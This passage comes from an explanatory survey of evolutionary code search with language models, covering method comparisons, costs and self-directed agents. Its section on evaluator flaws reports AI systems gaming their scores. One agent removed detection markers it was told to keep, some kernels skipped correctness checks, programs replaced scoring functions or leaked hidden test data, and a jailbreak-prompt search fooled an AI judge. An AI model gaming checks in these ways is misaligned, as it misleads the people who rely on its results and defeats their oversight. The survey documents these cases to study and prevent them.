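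Independent sampling gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt repeatedly and kept the best program. Sequential sampling first generated 20 programs, then added three of them to the prompt with their scores and generated 20 more. It selected the three at random from the programs that had run successfully, so a high score gave a program no advantage. After ten rounds, the search started again from scratch.

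ShinkaEvolve also used two cheaper Gemini models and produced 500 to 800 programs on its $20 budget. The researchers adjusted some of its settings because it was not competitive at the defaults. All three methods received the same prompts, which contained little expert advice.

Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of the nine problems, with four wins and two ties. Independent sampling did so on four, with two wins and two ties. These are five of the nine problems:

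| Problem | Better score | ShinkaEvolve | Independent | Sequential | AlphaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packing 26 circles | Higher | 2.63598 | 2.632 | 2.63590 | 2.63586 |
| Heilbronn triangles | Higher | 0.0356 | 0.0334 | 0.0365 | 0.0365 |
| Sums and differences of sets | Higher | 1.1095 | 1.1237 | 1.1178 | 1.1584 |
| Uncertainty inequality | Lower | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 | 0.3521 |
| Touching balls in 11 dimensions | Higher | 402 | 438 | 438 | 593 |

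AlphaEvolve's results are only a reference point, since it probably had a much larger budget and more expert advice.

Gideoni and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the two simple methods are still a form of code evolution. Both generate many variants and use the scores to keep one, and sequential sampling also builds on earlier programs. The experiment therefore counts against complicated rules for choosing parents, not against variation and selection. The Heilbronn problem is to place points in a triangle so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Sequential sampling scored 9% higher than independent sampling on this problem, so inheritance seems to have helped.

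A better formulation improved the bound for the uncertainty inequality far more than any of the searches had. The inequality concerns how tightly a function and its Fourier transform can both be confined. The usual approach builds the function from four polynomials and searches for the best coefficients, which had lowered the bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues rescaled the polynomials to keep the calculations stable and allowed eight of them instead of four. All three methods then reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large. People used their understanding of the problem to devise the new formulation, but they still used search to find its coefficients.

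Expert advice can have a similar effect. ShinkaEvolve found its best-known result in all three runs with its standard prompt, which contains hints about circle packing, but in only one of three with a minimal prompt. The same hints made both simple methods worse, so a prompt written for one system doesn't necessarily make a comparison fair.

### Fair prices and repeated runs

Methods that generate the same number of programs may still use unequal budgets, because an evolutionary prompt contains the current program and often several others, while an independent sample needs only the task description. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 600 runs of OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve. Each evolutionary proposal used 16,000 to 39,000 tokens, compared with 4,000 to 6,000 for an independent sample, so matching the number of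 programs gave evolution about six times the token budget. The mobile-network experiment matched its methods by number of programs, so it may exaggerate the advantage of evolution.

The researchers then compared the methods at equal token cost, after removing programs that exploited flaws in the tests. In 12 of 15 combinations of system and task, the gap was 5% or less, and evolution led in all but one, a statistical tie with sampling slightly ahead. Evolution won by 23–28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem. Oved and colleagues think this problem offers a long series of improvements, so editing a good program keeps producing gains. On the other tasks, writing a new program worked almost as well as editing an existing one.

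These percentages can understate the benefit of evolution. In circle packing, two of the three systems beat independent sampling by about 4%, or roughly 0.1 in the sum of the radii, while AlphaEvolve's celebrated improvement on the previous record was less than 0.002. The comparison also stopped when the independent samples ran out, while evolution was still improving. By then, doubling the number of samples no longer helped in circle packing and raised the Heilbronn score by only 1.4%. Oved and colleagues therefore treat the measured advantages as minimums.

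Relying on single runs is another source of error. In an earlier study, *Evolution or Illusion?* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026), the same group ran each of the three systems 40 times per task, with 200 rounds per run. On a task about sending data cheaply between cloud servers, EvoX ranked last by its average single-run result but first by its best result from 40 runs. Some systems also gained more from additional runs than from longer ones. On another task, AdaEvolve did best when each run stopped after 40 rounds.

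This weakens the ranking from the $20 experiment, in which ShinkaEvolve had only one run per problem. The experiment still shows that simple methods can be competitive, but it can't establish which method is best.

### Thirty search strategies

Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger test in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*. They rebuilt the search procedures of OpenEvolve and TTT-Discover one feature at a time and compared 30 strategies. Pairing three mathematical problems with four open models of 3 to 120 billion weights gave them 12 combinations, and they generated more than 3.1 million programs in total. For TTT-Discover, they tested only the search procedure, without training the model.

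The baseline was greedy search, which always modifies the best program found so far. With the smaller models, it made 16 variants in each of 100 rounds, or 1,600 in total. It resembles the simple searcher in the 20-bit puzzle, which holds one string and keeps the better versions. The baseline therefore has variation, inheritance and selection, but no islands or varied archive.

The researchers ran each strategy five times per combination and compared the best result with the best of five baseline runs of greedy search, drawn repeatedly from a pool of 30 or 100. The most successful strategy usually modified the best program but chose a random earlier one 20% of the time. It beat greedy search on at least 7 of the 12 combinations in 91% of the draws.

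On its own, that result looks significant, with a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a strategy no better than greedy search would do at least this well only 2.3% of the time. But the researchers tested 30 strategies, and if 30 independent tests each have a 5% risk of a false positive, the chance of at least one is about 79%. They used Holm's correction, which in effect multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests. This raised it to 0.678, so they had no reliable evidence that any of the strategies was better than greedy search overall.

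The complete versions of OpenEvolve did worst, with only about 3% of the repeated comparisons showing them ahead of greedy search on most combinations. Gupta and colleagues matched the number of programs, not tokens, so OpenEvolve's longer prompts probably gave it a larger token budget, which makes its poor result more striking. Among the extra features of TTT-Discover's search, choosing parents by the promise of all their descendants helped with some combinations, especially on the Heilbronn problem, but searching deeper and modifying several parents at once didn't consistently add to the gain.

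Selection worked better when the researchers applied it to whole searches. The scores halfway through a run were a good guide to the final ones, so they simulated starting 12 searches with different strategies and stopping the weakest. Five searches continued after a quarter of the run, two after half and one after three-quarters. The total cost is

12 × 0.25 + 5 × 0.25 + 2 × 0.25 + 1 × 0.25 = 5

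full runs. This gave an average score of 85.75%, compared with 84.35% for five greedy runs and 84.54% for five runs with different strategies and no early stopping. But one combination, the smallest model on the Heilbronn problem, accounts for more than 60% of the gain over greedy search.

### New structure or better numbers

In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined the complete records of 121 runs to find out whether the searches invented new methods or only adjusted old ones, which final scores don't show. The runs covered 16 mathematical and programming tasks, five language models and four systems, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. Each run lasted 100 rounds.

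In a typical run, about 30% of the lines that the model added had appeared in an ancestor of the program and been deleted. In one run, the model changed a setting from 0.99992 to 0.99988, restored the old value a few rounds later, then deleted and restored it again. The share of recycled lines grew over time in 118 of the 121 runs. Pelleriti and colleagues describe the lines as exact copies, but according to their appendix, the figure also includes lines that differ only in their numbers, as well as trivial changes to comments or spacing. An old value may work better after other parts of the program have changed, so returning to it is not always a waste. Still, a search that kept a record of its deletions could avoid some of the repetition.

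The researchers then separated each program's structure, s, from its adjustable numbers, θ. For example, s might be a method that moves points around at random and gradually settles down, and θ might contain the size of the moves and the rate of settling. They define the "tuning gap" as

Δ = (best score of the evolutionary run) − (best score of s with any θ).

A large positive gap means evolution found a structure better than s. If the gap is zero or negative, tuning the numbers in s would have been enough to match the run's final result.

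To estimate it, the researchers took programs from the middle of a run and asked a language model to pick up to eight numbers to tune. They then used Bayesian optimisation to test 24 settings. Tuning improved 22 of 36 programs. For 15 of them, the researchers compared the tuned program with the best one from its entire evolutionary run, and the tuned program was at least as good in 13 cases. In a Heilbronn run, evolution reached a score of 0.521 after 100 rounds, while tuning an intermediate program gave 0.886.

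Ordinary tuning could therefore have produced much of the late progress in these mathematical runs. But the tuned programs already contained whatever structure the search had found by then, so the experiment doesn't show that tuning could replace the early rounds. It also didn't test whether the model could have written the same structure without the loop.

The types of edit support this division of labour. A language model sorted every edit into nine overlapping types, and its labels agreed well with a person's on a sample of 200. Tuning numbers was the most common type, while structural changes were rarer but more likely to help. Edits that replaced a core part of the algorithm had about 1.6 times the odds of improving the score that other edits had. For edits that added or removed an external software library, the odds were 3.6 times as high as for other edits, but there were only 104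 such library edits.

The winning program was a median of six edits from the starting program in the mathematical runs and four in the programming tasks. Most of the 100 rounds went into branches that contributed nothing to the final result. This may explain why sequential sampling, with ten rounds before each restart, could compete with hundreds of rounds of ShinkaEvolve.

### Small budgets and familiar problems

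Harder problems may need longer chains of improvements. AlphaEvolve's matrix multiplication program took 15 successive mutations, more than sequential sampling can make before restarting. In ThetaEvolve, a large archive became useful only after about 20,000 programs. Gideoni and colleagues generated at most 2,000 programs per method on each mathematical problem, and Gupta and colleagues generated at most 1,600 per run. These searches may have been too short for a varied archive to help.

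Gideoni and colleagues expect their conclusion to hold at larger budgets. They cite a later study by Tsoukalas and colleagues, in which a very simple system was competitive with AlphaEvolve at proving open mathematical theorems in experiments that cost hundreds of dollars each. This evidence is useful but limited, because proving theorems differs from improving a numerical score, and hundreds of dollars is a modest budget for a company.

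Rare successes are easy to miss in a small number of runs. FunSearch found its record cap set in 4 of 140 runs. At that rate, five runs have about a 13% chance of containing at least one success. The 30-strategy test could therefore miss a method that occasionally makes a major discovery, and the lack of a reliable winner doesn't prove that the strategies are equally good.

Nearly all the comparisons also rely on a few familiar problems, especially circle packing and Heilbronn triangles, for which people had already found good ways to express the problem as a program and score the answers. When several methods come close to the same limit, as they did on the original uncertainty inequality, the comparison can't show which is better. The 11-dimensional ball problem left plenty of room for a better search to score higher, since the simple methods reached at most 438 and AlphaEvolve reached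 593. But AlphaEvolve had advantages besides its loop, and nobody has yet given the simple methods the same budget and advice on that problem.

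## How selection exploits flaws in the evaluator

Every comparison between search methods relies on scores, which can be wrong. Selection keeps whatever scores well, including candidates that score well for the wrong reason, and a larger search finds more of these. If one candidate in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the evaluator, a search that tries ten candidates has a 0.1% chance of finding one, and a search that tries 10,000 has a 63% chance.

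A candidate can score too high because it was lucky or because it exploits a loophole in the evaluator. A lucky candidate usually scores lower when retested, and its offspring don't inherit the luck. A candidate that exploits a loophole gets the same false score every time and passes the exploit on to its offspring. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) warns that one such program can dominate parent selection, spreading its exploit through the population and making the rest of the search meaningless.

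### The luckiest of a hundred

Suppose a search produces 100 agents that would each solve exactly 50% of problems in the long run. The evaluator's test has a standard error of 2 points, so about two-thirds of the scores fall between 48% and 52%. The highest of the 100 scores is on average 2.5 standard errors above the true value, so the winner appears to solve about 55%. The winner would score about 3 points too high with 10 agents, and nearly 8 points too high with 10,000.

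If the agents do differ, the winner's lead reflects both real quality and luck. Suppose their true success rates have a standard deviation of 1 point, and luck adds noise with a standard deviation of 2 points. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2 points, and the winner scores about 5.6 points above average. On average, only 1²/(1² + 2²), or a fifth, of that lead is real, which is about 1 point.

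Gideoni and colleagues, who ran the $20 comparison of search methods, saw a similar effect when they searched for agent designs. Each design was a series of up to ten calls to a small language model, GPT-4.1 nano, for answering questions from AIME, an American maths contest. Independent sampling, ShinkaEvolve and the older system ADAS all scored designs on the 30 questions from 2024, asking each question three times. The chosen designs scored more than 10 points lower on the 2025 questions. A simple hand-made design, which asks the model several times and takes the most common answer, dropped only about 5 points, so the 2025 questions being harder probably explains only part of the fall.

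Luck could explain the rest. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that reducing the standard error to half a point would take more than 60 tests of each question. Because the error shrinks with the square root of the number of tests, three tests leave a standard error of about 2.2 points. With that much error, the best of 50 equally good designs would appear about 5 points better than it is. When the researchers tested the chosen designs ten times on the 2024 questions, the designs scored lower than they had during the search, and independent sampling lost its apparent lead over ShinkaEvolve.

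Repeating a test doesn't help if the program suits only the cases in it. Pelleriti and colleagues studied this using problems from AtCoder, a Japanese programming contest site that ranks entries on hidden tests. For 30 combinations of system and problem, they compared the starting program with the one that scored best on public tests during the search. Nine programs improved on both sets of tests, 12 showed no change on the hidden tests, and nine did worse on the hidden tests despite better public scores.

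Six of those nine losses were below 70 points on AtCoder's rating scale, and two of them (1 and 3 points) were too small to mean much. The other three ranged from 489 to 1,995 points. On one problem, OpenEvolve's program gained 1,606 points on the hidden tests while ShinkaEvolve's lost 1,610, so performance on the hidden tests could either improve or worsen sharply when the public score rose.

### Loopholes without any understanding

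Evolutionary search found loopholes long before language models wrote the variations. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers, several of which concern GenProg, a system that evolves repairs for faulty programs. Given a buggy sorting program and tests that checked whether the output was in order, GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it had nothing out of order. In another experiment, the tests compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the files, after which the tests gave perfect scores to that program and to others that were still broken.

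Charles Ofria found a subtler loophole while studying digital organisms, which are small programs that copy themselves. To stop them from evolving to copy faster, he tested every mutant in a separate environment and removed any that outpaced its parent. The copying rate rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs. Ofria then varied the inputs, but the organisms evolved to speed up only some of the time, so some of them still passed the test. He solved the problem by tracking copying rates in the main environment instead.

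None of these programs had any knowledge of testing. Blind changes and selection were enough.

### Loopholes in code evolution

A language model has learned how tests usually work, so in one edit it can write a trick that random mutation would almost never produce. *Coding or Cheating?* (2026) reports that nearly every coding model in its experiments tried to game the tests, even in an environment hardened against such attempts.

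In a side experiment with the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system whose agents rewrite their own code, one agent exploited a flaw in the evaluator. The agents' language model sometimes made up a tool call and its result, such as a list of passing tests, without running anything. Zhang and colleagues wanted to evolve agents that prevented this. The agents' code added special markers to the record of each real tool call, and the evaluator searched for these markers in the model's own text, where they would show that the model had imitated a tool call. One agent reached the highest possible score, 2, after only two modifications by removing the code that added the markers, although it had been told not to change them. The evaluator then had no markers to find, but the model still made up tool calls. The best agent that actually reduced the false reports scored 1.67.

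A flaw in the evaluator affected the published results of Sakana AI's AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write faster kernels for Nvidia's chips. In February 2025 Sakana claimed speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over ordinary PyTorch code, which outside analysts could not confirm. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025), the company then admitted that the system had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code, which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits the discovery to a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. Sakana's follow-up, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (2025), shows other kernels that pass a common benchmark's checks with fake speed-ups of 50 to 120 times, and introduces a stricter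 benchmark. False results are especially likely among the highest scores because a program that skips the work runs very fast.

Mathematical evaluators can have gaps as well. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, the study of AlphaEvolve on 67 problems, describes evaluators that had to check whether a function was positive everywhere but tested it only at separate points. For example, (x − 0.5)² − 0.1 is 0.15 at x = 0 and x = 1, but −0.1 halfway between them. A search rewarded for low values elsewhere will tend to find functions that dip below zero between the test points. AlphaEvolve also exploited unreliable answers from cheap language models in some evaluators. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a user describes an evolved program that defined a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant.

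In October 2026, Farahbakhsh, Sela and colleagues reported in *AgentDiscover* that evaluators from earlier research had flaws on at least five tasks. The table shows three of them.

| Task | Flaw | Score with exploit | Best honest score | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remove noise from a signal | Accepted an output of only two values | 0.926 | 0.795 | Check the output's length |
| Reorder a table so that a language model can reuse more of its work | Accepted rows that were not in the table | 0.994 | 0.737 | Compare the rows with the original |
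| Spread a model's work evenly over processors | Returned text printed by programs during the test | 0.201 | 0.153 | Withhold printed text |

The exploit in the last row took several programs to develop. The evaluator tested every program on the same workload data, which the agent was not allowed to see. Some programs printed the data, the evaluator passed the printed text back to the agent, and later programs contained the answers. The search built up this cheat through inheritance, the same way it normally accumulates improvements.

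Other flaws arose because the program ran in the same process as the code that scored it. In the signal task, one program replaced the function that measures correlation with one that always returned a billion, and received a score of 200 million. A score that high is easy to notice, but a score of 0.926 could be mistaken for a breakthrough.

### Remedies and their costs

Repeated scoring reduces the effect of luck, but not of a loophole that works every time. Halving the error takes four times as many tests. With a standard error of 2 points per test, two agents that differ by half a point need about 128 tests each before the difference is twice its standard error. Gideoni and colleagues estimate that testing an agent design usually costs $1 to $10, so this could cost more than $1,000 per design. They recommend giving every design a short test and retesting only the top 20%, which costs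 about half as much as giving them all the longer test. With this procedure and a better rule for comparing noisy scores, independent sampling found a design that beat all the earlier ones and roughly matched a vote over ten answers.

Hidden tests catch programs that fit only the public cases, but the hidden cases can't guide the search. They also lose their value if developers keep using the results to choose between candidates, because the hidden cases then become part of the selection. Hiding the evaluator's code gives only partial protection. Zhang and colleagues hid the functions meant to detect false reports, and an agent still got around them, although such gaming was more frequent when the functions were visible.

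Exact checking can close a loophole completely. For the positive function, suppose the slope never exceeds L and the test points are h apart. If the value is at least Lh/2 at every test point, the function can't fall below zero between them. But someone has to prove the limit on the slope, and the safety margin rejects some valid functions.

A formal proof can cover infinitely many cases, too many to test one by one. AlphaEvolve found new Kakeya sets, sets in a finite geometry that contain a line in every direction, and the evaluator measured them for only some prime numbers. Other Google systems then wrote a general proof for a three-dimensional construction and translated it into Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. In four dimensions, the proof involved elliptic curves and was too hard for the system Google used for translation in 2025, so the mathematicians had to check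 it by hand.

Isolation prevents a candidate from changing its own score. Farahbakhsh and colleagues run each program in a separate container without access to private data, and calculate the score in a process that the program can't enter. They also withhold the program's error messages, because these could leak test data. The drawback is that systems such as GEPA use error messages to learn what to repair. Marking which code can be edited may not be enough to protect the rest. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) reports that OpenEvolve did not enforce these markers, and one program got an inflated score by changing code outside them.

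Reading the winning programs can reveal tricks that nobody thought to test for, but it takes time. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) used Sakana's archive of about 30,000 kernels for comparison on 59 problems. For each problem, the researchers reviewed kernels for gaming, starting with the fastest, until one passed. Reviewing only the final winners takes less work than reviewing everything, but by then a cheat may have shaped the whole search. *Effective Harness Engineering* therefore has a second AI agent read every candidate that passes the tests and bar any cheats from becoming parents, which adds another agent session per candidate.

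Selection can also exploit flaws in an AI evaluator. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts a project that used MAP-Elites to search for prompts that make a language model give unsafe answers, while a second model scored how dangerous the answers were. The search found and favoured prompts so unusual that the second model scored safe answers as unsafe. The researchers replaced the scores with a judge that compared answers with each other, which was harder, but still possible, to fool.

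### Goals that are hard to score

These remedies work best when people can state exactly what they want and a computer can check it. A computer can check whether circles packed in a square overlap, for example, so a search can safely pursue improvements in the sixth decimal place. For goals such as a clear explanation or a trustworthy agent, the evaluator has to be a person, a model or an indirect measure, and its errors may be larger than the differences between good candidates. Early in a search, even a rough score can separate working programs from broken ones. Later, real improvements are smaller and harder to find, so a growing share of apparent progress may come from errors in the score.

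The signal task shows how this can happen without cheating. After Farahbakhsh and colleagues had corrected the length check, the score still rewarded smoothness too much. The right answer, the exact noise-free signal, scores only 0.727. The best program from each of the five search systems they compared scored higher, up to 0.795. A search that uses only this score would discard the right answer in favour of a wrong one, and more computation would not correct the error.

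People can keep repairing the evaluator only if they recognise each wrong result and know how to rule it out. Lehman and colleagues describe a project in which William Punch and a group of physicists tried to evolve low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The physicists had tested their energy model carefully, yet the search placed all the atoms at the same point in space. They changed the model to forbid this, and the next results broke a different physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

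## Agents that direct their own search

In most of the code-evolution systems described so far, a search controller chooses which earlier programs to show the language model, and the model only writes the next one. During 2026, several research groups gave some or all of the controller's work to the model. In their systems, the model runs as a coding agent that can look up old attempts, test ideas and change its plan before it submits a program for scoring.

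An agent that directs its own search works without a fixed, human-written controller. It still uses variation and selection if it generates alternatives and uses their scores to decide which to build on. Removing the controller therefore doesn't by itself show that better designers need less search.

Some systems let the agent direct only part of the search. In *AlgoEvo* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), an agent decides when to inspect, edit, diagnose or test a program, but a fixed formula determines which earlier design guides the agent. The formula adds a bonus for designs the agent has rarely used, much as ShinkaEvolve does when choosing between language models. On two route-planning problems, AlgoEvo found its best program after about 35 of the 500 tests allowed. The program was 4–7% better than the best from older methods, which used all 500 tests and the same model, GPT-4o mini.

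### Fewer rules and stronger models

If hand-written rules hold capable models back, a stronger model should help most where there are the fewest rules. In September 2026, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues tested this in *SimpleEvol* with ten language models. The models wrote programs for three problems: finding a short route through many cities, planning deliveries for vehicles with limited capacity, and ordering jobs on a line of machines.

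The researchers measured how much human design each system contains with the sum

M + K + log₁₀(1 + Q).

M is the number of parts that steer the search, K is the number of kinds of request to the model, and Q is the number of model calls. Evolution of Heuristics (EoH), an evolutionary system with four kinds of variation, scores 2 + 4 + 2.9 = 8.9. ReEvo, which also has the model reflect on earlier results, scores 9.1. The researchers' system, SimpleEvol, scores 1 + 2 + 3.0 = 6.0.

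They scored performance as one divided by the gap to a reference solution, so a gap of 10% scores 10 and a gap of 5% scores 20. They plotted performance against each model's strength on four standard benchmarks and fitted a straight line. A steeper line means a system gains more from a stronger model.

| System | Human design | Slope, city routes | Slope, deliveries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleEvol | 6.0 | 2.19 | 6.21 |
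| FunSearch | 6.9 | 1.82 | 5.44 |
| EoH | 8.9 | 1.51 | 3.66 |
| ReEvo | 9.1 | 0.82 | 2.08 |

The slopes follow the amount of human design exactly, but they are a flawed measure. If one system's gaps are always 20% smaller than another's, whichever model they use, its scores are 1.25 times as high and its slope is 1.25 times as steep, even though a stronger model shrinks both systems' gaps in the same proportion. This could explain much of SimpleEvol's small lead over FunSearch, but not its lead over ReEvo. On city routes with GPT-5-mini, the strongest model in the study, SimpleEvol performed about 1.5 times as well as ReEvo, but its slope was 2.7 times as steep. SimpleEvol also ranked first more often as the models got stronger, especially on deliveries.

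The comparison covers only four systems, and they differ in more than their number of rules. Each system wrote up to 820 programs per run, regardless of the model. The study shows that stronger models got better results from the same number of trials, but not whether they could have managed with fewer.

SimpleEvol was built to remove nearly all human rules, and it has no population, islands or parent selection. The model writes one program after another, with a record of recent attempts and regular summaries of older ones. The summaries always include the best program so far, which is a simple form of selection, and this turned out to be the most important part. When Zhu and colleagues removed the best program, the gap on deliveries to 50 customers rose from 3.1% to 11.5%. Removing the summaries raised it to 7.4%. They used a weak model, GPT-4.1-nano, for this test, so a stronger one might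 depend less on being given its best program.

### An agent in charge of the search

Farahbakhsh and colleagues, who found the flawed evaluators, went further in October 2026 with their own system, AgentDiscover. It stores every idea and program in a database and records which programs came from which. A coding agent can run any query on the database. For example, asking for the best program under each idea gives the selection rule of MAP-Elites. Another query gives the rule of Monte Carlo tree search, which divides effort among branches according to their past results. The agent can use these rules, combine them or ignore them.

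The researchers tested AgentDiscover on 24 problems. They compared it with systems that have controllers and with CORAL, a slightly older system in which several long-running agents share their attempts and notes and choose for themselves what to build on. One problem was to make a program run in as few cycles as possible on a simulated processor. Every system used Claude Opus 5, and the table shows the fewest cycles each had reached at each level of spending.

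| System | $25 | $50 | $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShinkaEvolve | 1,344 | 1,218 | 1,187 |
| OpenEvolve | 1,248 | 1,213 | 1,174 |
| CORAL | 1,257 | 1,214 | 1,148 |
| EvoX | 1,225 | 1,153 | 1,098 |
| AgentDiscover | 1,016 | 976 | 960 |

AgentDiscover did better with $25 than any other system did with $100. But CORAL stayed behind EvoX throughout, so putting an agent in charge was not enough by itself. On eleven other tasks, where all the systems used Claude Opus 4.6 and tried at most 100 programs, CORAL always matched or beat the three systems with controllers, and AgentDiscover always matched or beat CORAL. On five past AtCoder programming contests, AgentDiscover's programs would have come first among the original entrants each time, while OpenEvolve's would have placed between first and 37th. All these results come from single runs, so the small differences mean little.

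Farahbakhsh and colleagues gave the agents the means to use population-style rules but didn't analyse which strategies they used, so nobody knows how often the agents chose such rules. An agent that always asked for the best program under each idea would be running MAP-Elites without a controller, and one that always edited the top program would be running greedy search. The researchers also didn't compare weaker and stronger models on the same task.

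They studied three other features. An agent's session ends when the agent decides it is stuck, or when rereading its long record costs more than starting again. A fresh agent then takes over with the same database but none of the old reasoning. After more than five programs without progress, a reset raised both the chance of an improvement and its size. In one run, every improvement came just after a reset. The agents partly chose when to reset, so this was not a controlled experiment, but it suggests that a single agent can get stuck on one approach much as a population can, and that restarting restores some variety.

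Farahbakhsh and colleagues found that four agents working at once reached good solutions sooner than a single agent, but they saw no clear difference between the two setups at equal cost. They tested only one scheduling task, with five runs of each setup.

An optional "meta agent" reads the records of past sessions and writes advice on how to search. To test it, the researchers copied unfinished runs at 15 points and gave the advice only to the copies. Within two new programs, 73% of the copies had beaten the previous best, compared with 33% of the original runs. This is fairly direct evidence that better understanding reduces the number of trials needed. But the advice came from Claude Opus 4.6 and the searching agent was the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, so some of the benefit may have come from consulting a stronger model.

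### Experiments between submissions

Unlike a model inside a fixed loop, AgentDiscover's agents chose what to build on and could run experiments before submitting a program. *AgenticEvolve* (Peng, Lan and colleagues, 2026) separates these two advantages. Its system keeps islands, a MAP-Elites archive for each island and regular migration. Each island has one agent, which runs it for the whole search and can accept or ignore programs from neighbouring islands. Before each submission, the agent may run up to ten experiments of its own design. The researchers compared this system with an otherwise identical system without experiments, and with OpenEvolve.

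In one task, items of 20 to 100 units arrive one at a time, and the evolved program chooses a bin for each. Each bin holds 150 units. The table shows how far the number of bins used exceeded a theoretical minimum, averaged over five runs, with the cost per run in brackets.

| Model | Agents with experiments | Agents without experiments | OpenEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 3.4% ($1.08) | 5.5% ($0.42) | 5.7% ($3.06) |
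| GLM-5.3-Flash | 4.5% ($4.48) | 6.3% ($0.56) | 5.5% ($0.69) |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 3.7% ($3.69) | 6.0% ($0.34) | 6.1% ($1.10) |

The agents with experiments did best with every model, and also did best on a second task, scheduling jobs in a workshop. Agents without experiments did not differ significantly from OpenEvolve on either task with any model. Most of the gain therefore seems to have come from the experiments, and little from letting the agent choose what to build on. With only five runs of each kind, the comparison could have missed a modest difference. With GLM, the extra experiments cost enough that OpenEvolve packed bins about equally well for the same money.

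One agent's first ten experiments show what it gained. The starting rule put each item into the fullest bin that could take it. The agent generated 400 sequences of items and found that 58% of the wasted space was in bins with less than 20 units left, which no item could fill. It then estimated the eventual waste, U, for a bin with any amount of space left. Below 20 units, all the space is wasted. Above 20, the expected waste was between 7 and 11 units. The agent's new rule scores a bin with L units left, for an item of size s, mainly by

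U(L) − U(L − s).

Suppose an item of 50 units could go into a bin with 65 units left or one with 100, and U is 9 for every bin with more than 20 units left. The old rule picks the first bin and leaves 15 units that nothing can fill. The new rule gives the first bin a score of 9 − 15 = −6 and the second a score of 9 − 9 = 0, so it picks the second. This first submission reduced the excess on the hidden test from 6.6% to 5.4%.

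In five of the six combinations of task and model, agents that could run experiments needed at most 20 scored programs to match the final result of OpenEvolve, which ran for 180 rounds. But that count excludes the trials inside the experiments, which agents ran in a private workspace instead of through the evaluator. The bin-packing agent, for example, described its waste curve with 13 numbers and adjusted them one at a time, testing the changes on its own sequences and keeping those that worked.

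Another of the researchers' tests, on recovering equations from data, shows this more clearly. One equation described a population whose growth rises and falls at an unknown frequency. Once the frequency is fixed, the other constants are easy to calculate. Agents that could run experiments varied the frequency privately, without using up scored submissions, and selected the value with the smallest error. Two of their three islands recovered the equation with their first submission. Without experiments, one island used the same variation and selection through scored submissions, trying frequencies from its 54th program until its 107th came close enough.

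Across twelve such equations, agents that could run experiments submitted 316 programs and recovered eleven equations, apart from negligible extra terms. Agents without experiments submitted 3,988 programs and recovered six equations. The first group also cost about half as much in total, so the experiments must have reduced the total work as well as replacing some of the submissions. The researchers ran each method only once per equation and never removed the islands or the archive, so their results don't show whether an agent that can experiment still needs either.

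Vesper, the system in *Effective Harness Engineering*, also shifts effort away from making more candidates. It puts coding agents inside an island search in which a fixed rule picks the parents. Peng and colleagues report the paper's finding that, for the same number of tokens, reasoning more about fewer candidates worked better than making more of them. Reasoning alone has limits, however. Without tools for running code, DeepSeek produced worse programs in OpenEvolve than the agents that could experiment, even though it wrote an average of 15,000 to 27,000 tokens per request, compared with about 1,000 for the agents.

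### Rules that agents write for themselves

Organon, a system from Ahmed and colleagues, lets an agent rewrite its own search procedures. It begins with an ordinary evolutionary loop that favours high-scoring parents and keeps the best programs. The agent changed its procedures on all 21 tasks, usually making the first change after about four programs, and made a median of 11 changes per run.

The agent kept variation and selection but made them more elaborate. On every task it changed how it made variations, and on 14 tasks it developed ways to combine programs. It often measured what worked before making a change. On one AtCoder problem, combining programs had improved the score by 4.3 points on average and other changes by 0.5, so the agent raised the share of attempts that combined programs from one-third to two-thirds. On another, edits of 20 to 140 lines had improved 24 of 61 programs,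 while larger edits had improved one of 11, so it favoured the smaller edits.

The agent also rediscovered why it helps to keep candidates that don't score best. On a problem about moving stacked boxes, it noticed that major redesigns succeeded only when they started from programs smaller than about 27 kilobytes. Its survival rule had been deleting these programs because longer ones scored higher. It changed the rule so that the best compact program always survived, much as MAP-Elites keeps the best candidate in each cell of its grid.

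Organon's designers gave it an initial evolutionary loop and separate slots for selection, variation and survival, so a change to its search was likely to be a change to one of these. It was therefore not a neutral test of what agents prefer. Ahmed and colleagues point out that on 14 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the agent's first change to its search. But that change came after about four programs, out of up to 100 per task, so most of the improvement would have come later anyway. They didn't test the changes individually. On circle packing and Heilbronn triangles, Organon did worse than EvoX and ShinkaEvolve despite its freedom to change its search.

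The researchers also argue that explicit rules are worth keeping because an agent deciding step by step tends to concentrate on the best program so far. They cite a system whose coordinating agent did this even when its prompts discouraged it. This tendency may do less harm than they suggest, since none of the 30 fixed strategies Gupta and colleagues tested reliably beat always modifying the best program.

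### When repeated draws do as well

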